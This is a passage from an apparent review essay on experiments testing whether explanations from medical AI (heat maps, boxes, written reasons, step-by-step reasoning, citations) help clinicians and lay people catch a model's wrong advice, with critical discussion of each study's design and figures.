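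Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a positive effect. Many relied on clinicians' ratings of how clear an explanation was.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to study an alert much like the one for sepsis. The model used 55 features recorded over time to estimate the risk that a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians considered five artificial but realistic patients whom the model had flagged as high risk. For each patient, they saw three explanations: a feature attribution, a changed version of the patient's record that would not have set off the alert, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to set it off.

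Participants rated from −2 to +2 how strongly they agreed that they understood each explanation and that it had increased their trust in and understanding of the model. They also ranked the five features that best showed the patient was at risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Explanation | Increased trust | Increased understanding of the model | Understood the explanation | Changes to the ranking |
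|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Changed version of the record | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored significantly better on all four measures, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give them priority. The differences are small on a scale from −2 to +2, and they concern how clinicians felt, since the study didn't ask anyone to predict anything. All five patients were above the model's threshold, so participants never saw a patient below it and had little chance to learn where it lies. With little extra work, the researchers could have tested whether participants had learned this by adding a few patients and asking whether the model would flag them.

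Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not match objective measures, and there is evidence that clinicians' ratings don't. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who saw six kinds of AI output. Their comprehension varied with the kind of output, and they often overestimated it. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas's specialists predicted more than a third of the system's decisions incorrectly, but then gave a median rating of 8 out of 10 when asked whether the explanations let them understand how it reached a decision. Ratings from Hase and Bansal's students and Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers had also failed to match objective measures. Medical training doesn't seem to remove this mismatch, perhaps because knowing what every feature means makes an explanation feel familiar.

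Physicians also considered explanations more important after working through the five patients than before, while nurses' opinion did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow a fixed protocol after an alert, so knowing the reason for it changes little about what they do next. Melissa Beebe had such a protocol to follow when she received the sepsis alert.

Showing clinicians where a model fails may teach them more than explaining its individual outputs. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested 20 Dutch radiologists with an AI that finds lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. All first took a tutorial that used three CT scans to illustrate the AI's abilities, false alarms and misses. Half also answered questions about the AI and received feedback. Both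 versions significantly improved the radiologists' knowledge of how the AI works and behaves. The study had no group without a tutorial, so part of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice.

The radiologists then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's recommendations. Half of the radiologists also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location as an explanation. Trust in the AI fell significantly in this group, and they changed their assessments about as often as those who saw no explanation. Ewals and colleagues think trust fell because the listed characteristics did not always support the AI's estimate of malignancy. But two expert radiologists had written the characteristics by hand, which the participants did not know. The mismatch was therefore partly between the AI and human experts, and the radiologists who lost some trust may have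 been right to do so.

### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

To find out what expertise changes, researchers have to give the same explanations to people with different levels of expertise. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, on a much larger scale than the studies above, but they measured participants' diagnoses rather than their predictions of the model. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the preprint.

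In the first experiment, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. In the second, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of rashes and other conditions and gave up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the photographs. In addition, 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

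Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with no further explanation
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same with three similar images that carried the label the AI had chosen
- the same with written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images

The similar images and the written reasons could only support the AI's answer. The images always had the label the AI had predicted, whereas the examples in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study came with true labels that could contradict the model. The written reasons did not describe how the AI had reached its diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and asked it to justify the diagnosis, whether or not it was correct.

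The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to lay people's accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. The extra loss from written reasons, compared with the diagnosis alone, was statistically significant, but the overall differences between displays were not.

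In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just read in a tutorial that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma. The mole may have been asymmetric, but that did not make it a melanoma, and lay people had too little experience with odd-looking moles to know this. Poor explanations could also persuade them. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated low in quality still raised accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did.

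Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by more than right advice raised it, but they may have been slightly less likely to follow wrong advice than right advice. Without help, they were right about 70% of the time. If that held both for photographs where the advice was right and for those where it was wrong, right advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while wrong advice could lower it by up to 70. When they saw only the diagnosis, their accuracy rose by 29% of the possible gain with right advice and fell by 21% of the possible loss with wrong advice. When they also saw written reasons, these figures were 45% and 30%.

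Whether written reasons improve overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, written reasons would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but an explanation that leads someone not to see a doctor about a melanoma does far more harm than one that leads to a needless visit. AI help raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people got better at recognising harmless moles. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, these figures imply that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

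### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

Physicians gained most from the diagnosis alone, which raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 26 points, compared with about 18 for written reasons. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference between the diagnosis alone and written reasons was not significant. The data are compatible with written reasons lowering physicians' accuracy by as much as 21 points or raising it by as much as four, relative to the diagnosis alone.

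Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This agrees with Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory, in which people need subject knowledge to catch an error.

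The physicians' results are weak evidence for it, however. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they had to name a disease from a single photograph with no patient history. Wrong advice could lower their accuracy by about 11 points at most. If a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the score did not change, even though the physician had followed bad advice. The lay task had only two possible answers, so when the advice was wrong, accuracy showed exactly how often people followed it. A fair comparison of the groups would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

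Physicians did not simply copy the AI. Copying it would have made their first choice right about 79% of the time, but with its help that choice was right in only about a third of cases. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose by 43.5 points, twice the rise for the first choice. Many physicians probably added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. A doctor might reasonably treat a colleague's suggestion the same way, and doing so would limit the harm from a wrong one.

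The experiment also made the AI look more accurate than it was. Xu and colleagues selected cases so that physicians saw the model reach 79% accuracy. Its accuracy on the four main diseases in the experiment was about 48% when each disease counted equally. If physicians had seen that many more errors, they might have learned to ignore the model, or its wrong advice might have done more harm.

Medical students provide a better test of expertise than lay people because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right only on cases that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval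 0.4 to 13.0). In the two groups combined, participants who knew more about skin disease also tended to defer less.

This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Each participant saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such cases about 78% of the time, and would count as deferential. More knowledgeable people would be less likely to count as deferential even if they followed the AI just as often. The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. The student comparison therefore supports the idea that expertise protects people from wrong advice, but the effect is small and could partly come from how the researchers defined deference.

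Written reasons did have one clear advantage for physicians, which was to make their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without the AI. For lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. The advantage for physicians could matter even if their accuracy stays the same, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or refer the patient. Explanations may help experts judge themselves, as in the delegation experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, without helping them judge the model.

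### Who decides first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In one version, participants diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the other, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. By the second answer, everyone had seen the same information, and the order made no significant difference to accuracy for either lay people or physicians.

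Seeing the AI first may still have made people more deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average, though the increase was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that even physicians can anchor on a fluent explanation if they read it before forming their own view, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

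The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for physicians is limited. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. Committing to an opinion before seeing the AI's conclusion also takes time and requires a clinician who can form one unaided. Radiologists can usually do this from a scan, but a nurse who receives an alert about a patient in another room sees the AI's conclusion first.

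## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment diagnosed so few skin conditions correctly without help that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. To measure how well clinicians catch a model's errors, researchers need cases that clinicians usually get right and a comparison group that sees the advice without an explanation.

Participants in these experiments see the model's diagnosis before they answer and aren't asked to predict it. The experiments therefore test whether participants detect the model's errors and can't measure a simulation gain. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) argues that prediction tests are of limited use in radiology, where a model's predictions are highly nuanced and its explanations are complex and specific to each diagnosis.

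The results are still relevant to the earlier findings because some of the explanations are of the same kinds that lay people saw in prediction tests, such as Grad-CAM maps and written reasons. Clinicians also have the subject knowledge that, according to Chen, Feng and colleagues, people need in order to recognise an error from an explanation.

### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

In a 2023 JAMA experiment, Jabbour and colleagues built models with a known flaw. One model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the models to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure.

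Each clinician read nine case descriptions with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, according to The Hospitalist. For each patient, they assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a fictional colleague. Three of the six predictions were systematically biased, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

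Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The maps for the biased models showed the flaw. When a model relied on the patient's age, its map highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. Because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, clinicians had good reason to disregard that prediction.

The table shows the change in percentage points from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was about 73%.

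| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

If the heat maps had led every clinician to ignore the biased predictions, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. The heat maps restored only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to McKnight's Senior Living. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. But accuracy fell slightly more without them, so the experiment shows that the heat maps failed to help rather than that they did harm.

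Nearly 67% of the clinicians were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many may not have known what to look for. A clinician who doesn't expect a model to use the wrong part of an image may see a highlighted bone as a quirk of the display.

Heat maps also add little when the model has no deliberate flaw. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant.

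Another experiment was more encouraging for feature attributions. Aslan (2024), in *The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis*, tested how well different explanations helped 202 medical experts notice that an AI had made the wrong diagnosis. Attributions helped most, but the result is preliminary, and the best of several formats isn't necessarily better than no explanation. An explanation could also help people reject misdiagnoses just by making them suspicious of every diagnosis, so a full test would have to include correct ones.

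### Boxes and typical images

Heat maps from a real model can be vague or misplaced, so a poor result may reflect the quality of the map. To avoid this problem, one experiment used explanations that three expert radiologists made by hand. The participants were 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two.

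Some physicians received local explanations, which concern the case at hand, in the form of boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others received global explanations, which concern how the AI works in general, in the form of a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis and a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's.

| | Local (box) | Global (typical image) |
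|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did significantly better with boxes when the advice was right. They did slightly worse with boxes when it was wrong. That second difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Physicians with boxes also came to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that physicians relied on the advice without verifying it.

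Neither explanation protected much against errors. One X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI reported the hernia and marked it with a box, 71 of 73 physicians gave the right diagnosis. When it labeled the same X-ray normal, only 5 of 23 physicians in the box group got it right. Every physician saw some explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind was better or worse than advice alone.

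In a smaller experiment, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for a possible lesion. On four X-rays with cancer, the AI wrongly reported that nothing was abnormal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% when they saw only the AI's verdict, and 20.7% when the AI also drew boxes on the X-rays it classified as abnormal.

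No boxes marked the missed cancers, so the boxes can't have directly helped the radiologists find them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

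Kayser and colleagues compared heat maps with written reasons and included a condition without explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the suggestion with written reasons
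- the suggestion with both

Each X-ray came with patient information and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was correct on 70% of the X-rays. Participants believed they were using a different AI in each condition, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the reasons to fit the classifier's suggestion.

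Three experienced radiologists decided which suggestions were right. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct information each explanation contained. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how accurately its explanation identified features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation could therefore score well even when the diagnosis was wrong, as it might if it accurately described a shadow that looks like bleeding in the lung but has another cause.

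Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | *Revealing*: the poor explanation can expose the error | *Misleading*: accurate details make the error convincing |
| **AI right** | *Confusing*: the poor explanation casts doubt on a right answer | *Convincing*: accurate details support a right answer |

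They call revealing and convincing explanations "insightful" because their quality correctly indicates whether the AI is right. They call confusing and misleading explanations "deceptive".

Averaged over all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only written reasons were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps. Written reasons were most harmful when their details were accurate. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than if they saw no explanation.

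Participants also tended to accept suggestions with poor written reasons, which helped them when the AI was right. In those cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate than with poor heat maps and 5.7 points more accurate than with poor combined explanations. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they read written reasons, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Written reasons seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, regardless of the quality of those reasons.

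People were more sensitive to the quality of the heat maps. Deceptive maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and participants who correctly rejected a suggestion found its map more useful when the map was poor. A map that highlights the wrong place can warn users that the suggestion may be wrong, but the same weakness is apparently harder to notice in a fluent sentence.

Participants did best with insightful combined explanations. They were 6.3 points more accurate than those without explanations, 7.1 points more accurate than those with written reasons alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those with heat maps alone. Elsewhere, the paper gives the gain from insightful combined explanations as 4.3 points. Deceptive combined explanations lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, though this effect was not quite significant. The benefit of insightful combined explanations remained after correction for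 the number of comparisons, but some of the study's other effects disappeared.

Clinicians can't choose to see only insightful explanations, so the benefit in practice depends on whether a tool's explanations get worse when its diagnoses are wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong suggestions usually came with much less accurate explanations, which is encouraging. Developers could test their own tools the same way, by asking radiologists to rate a sample of explanations.

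Participants also took longer when they saw explanations. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the suggestion alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with written reasons and 43.1 with both. They spent about as long on cases with poor explanations as on cases with good ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning and citations

The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

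One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was not. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

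| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

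Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list supports this conclusion, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone doesn't, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The reasoning's advantage over the diagnosis alone probably came mainly from cases in which GPT-4 was right, since radiologists followed correct diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning.

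GPT-4 also got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. That case could account for between one and almost five of the seven points, depending on how often radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis found the right one themselves. Reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But in the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, radiologists were not significantly more accurate with reasoning (94.0%) than with the diagnosis alone (89.6%). Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help made a larger difference.

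The reasoning may not have helped radiologists find errors, but it made them more accurate without making them clearly more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The list didn't have this advantage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. However, the three outputs were wrong about different numbers of patients, and some of the list's errors may have been harder to recognise.

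A physician can check step-by-step reasoning only against their own knowledge, but a citation gives them a source to consult. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

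Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The physicians' judgement of the sources was closely linked to what they did when either they or CORA, but not both, had the right answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
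| CORA wrong, physician right: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column fits well with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations should let people check the answer. When the sources didn't seem to support a wrong answer, nearly every physician kept the right one. The left-hand column shows a problem with such checking, which is that a source can appear to support a wrong answer. A physician who finds such support may be more confident in the error than one who never checked.

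The groups for wrong answers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign how well the sources appeared to support an answer, so physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Everyone saw citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the overall gain came from the citations rather than the answers.

### Explanations in clinical terms

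Experts might benefit more from explanations that use the same concepts they do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 76 dermatologists were given explanations of this kind while telling melanomas from harmless moles. The AI named a feature that dermatologists learn to look for, such as radial lines at the edge of the mole, and marked where it was. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well. With the explanation added, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

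The gain was significant, even though the dermatologists already had an AI's diagnosis to work with. But they always saw the explanations in the second round, with the same 16 images, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often in that round, in 87.4% of cases, up from 85.5% (counts from the preprint by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024). Without separate results for right and wrong advice, it is unclear whether the explanations helped dermatologists catch errors or mostly led them to accept right diagnoses.

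Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined a case more closely when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was similar without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists used what the explanations said.

Replacing some explanations with nonsense tests more directly whether clinicians read them. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using an AI that recommends insulin doses. Its normal explanations list the factors behind a dose, such as recent blood glucose, and how much each one raised or lowered the dose. The researchers had adjusted the method so that these explanations agreed with medical knowledge.

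Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds, at least a week apart. Their doses differed from those an expert panel recommended by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 with both.

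For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians still saw the AI's recommended dose, and nobody told them the explanation was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

Shuffling the explanations made a difference, which suggests that the clinicians read at least some of them. The evidence is weak because the experiment had only eight clinicians and ten cases, and because its measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that an explanation made no sense, and sensibly became less confident, would have scored worse. Kayser and colleagues would call a shuffled explanation of a good dose confusing. Using such an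 explanation tests whether a bad explanation can turn people against good advice, but it doesn't show whether good explanations can protect them when the advice is bad.

### Expertise

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

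| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a test with only right suggestions would have shown hardly any effect of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

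This experiment compared groups of radiologists, not explanations. Findings are less consistent on who benefits from an explanation. In the insulin study, junior clinicians improved significantly with the AI's dose and explanation, while senior clinicians did not. Kayser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations helped physicians who were not specialists in the task. Both results fit the idea that people benefit most if they know enough to judge an explanation but still make many mistakes. Among the 76 dermatologists, however, the gain from explanations was unrelated to experience.

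The best format may also depend on expertise. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes helped non-radiologists more than typical images only when the AI was right and its stated confidence was high. For radiologists, boxes had a clear advantage only when the AI was right and its stated confidence was low. Perhaps non-radiologists found boxes especially persuasive when stated confidence was high, whereas radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence advice unless boxes showed them where to look.

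Radiologists were also better at recognising useful advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other physicians. A test with lay people would probably have underestimated the radiologists' ability.

### The share of wrong advice

In most of these experiments, the AI made far more errors than a hospital would accept from a diagnostic tool. The share of wrong AI diagnoses was 25% in the experiment with boxes and typical images, 30% in Kayser and colleagues' study and between 20% and 35% in Spitzer and colleagues'. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the predictions were systematically biased. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether clinicians are better at rejecting wrong advice when it is more common.

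Which display looks best depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with typical images, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. If physicians behaved the same way at any error rate, boxes would lead to higher overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than 75% of the time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a less favourable balance in an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations and separate advice from each type of data to the overall advice raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. But it also reduced the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the same calculation, these additions would lead to better decisions if the AI was wrong less than about 53% of the time. The experiment found no improvement in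 people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

An explanation that only makes people agree more will therefore seem to help in any test of a fairly accurate model. In an extreme case, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from an experiment that included only correct advice. Such a test can show that explanations reduce unwarranted distrust, which is useful if clinicians are ignoring a good tool. But a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's errors needs to know how they respond in the few cases when it is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide this.

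### Which lay findings recur

Written reasons can persuade both lay people and clinicians. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In cases that people got wrong without AI and the AI got right, 88.9% of final answers were correct with explanations, compared with 76.4% without them. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, written reasons also led clinicians to agree more with wrong suggestions, despite their medical training.

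Clinicians' preferences are as poor a guide to usefulness as those of lay people. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants on average ranked the AI with written reasons first, even though this format made them least accurate when the AI was wrong. They ranked the AI with heat maps last, below the one without explanations, and thought it was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both used the same classifier.

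Lay people had some success using heat maps to discover a model's shortcut, but Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did not. The crowd workers who discovered the role of snow in the wolf photographs had many examples to learn from, whereas the clinicians saw three biased predictions and had patients to diagnose. With similar practice, the clinicians might have learned to recognise the bias too, so their failure may have more to do with the task than with them. A hospital might therefore get more use from heat maps if a few people examined many of them before it adopted a tool.

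Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than written reasons helped lay people in most tests. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, for example, lay people's accuracy hardly changed. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the reasoning became more accurate and were no easier to mislead than those who saw only a diagnosis. Their expertise may have helped them follow the reasoning when it was sound, but the two studies also used different tasks and models. Giving radiologists and medical students the same reasoning, with the same errors, would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

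## Time pressure and working conditions

The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment spent about seven seconds longer on each X-ray when the AI's suggestion came with a written explanation. Suppose a tool is wrong about 5 X-rays in 100, and its explanations help a doctor catch one of those errors. The doctor would spend more than 11 extra minutes on the 100 X-rays to catch that one error. That could be worthwhile in a quiet clinic, but perhaps not in a crowded emergency department.

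Some experiments undercount the time people spend reading explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the explanations appeared word by word, and the clock started only when the whole text was on the screen. By this measure, only the most persuasive version slowed people down, but they could have read the other versions as the words appeared.

Checking an explanation also takes attention away from the case. A radiologist who is working out why a heat map highlights one part of a lung isn't searching the rest of it. Radiologists who don't have time for both may be tempted to use a quick rule, such as always following the tool or always ignoring it, and then the content of the explanation makes no difference to their decision.

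The rule people adopt may depend on when time runs short. People who see the AI's advice before deciding may not have time to move away from it, while people who have already decided may not have time to reconsider. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

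### Explanations with a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the explanation and the time limit. They asked 302 crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice, another also saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third read reasons that ChatGPT had written to justify the AI's label. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews.

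Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid a 50-cent bonus for each right answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The third paid the bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right resisted incorrect advice. Without a time limit or deduction, ChatGPT's reasons improved both rates. With the time limit, both rates dropped significantly in the group that read these reasons, and the improvement disappeared. Participants didn't run out of time, but the countdown seems to have made them rush, since they took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 under the other schemes.

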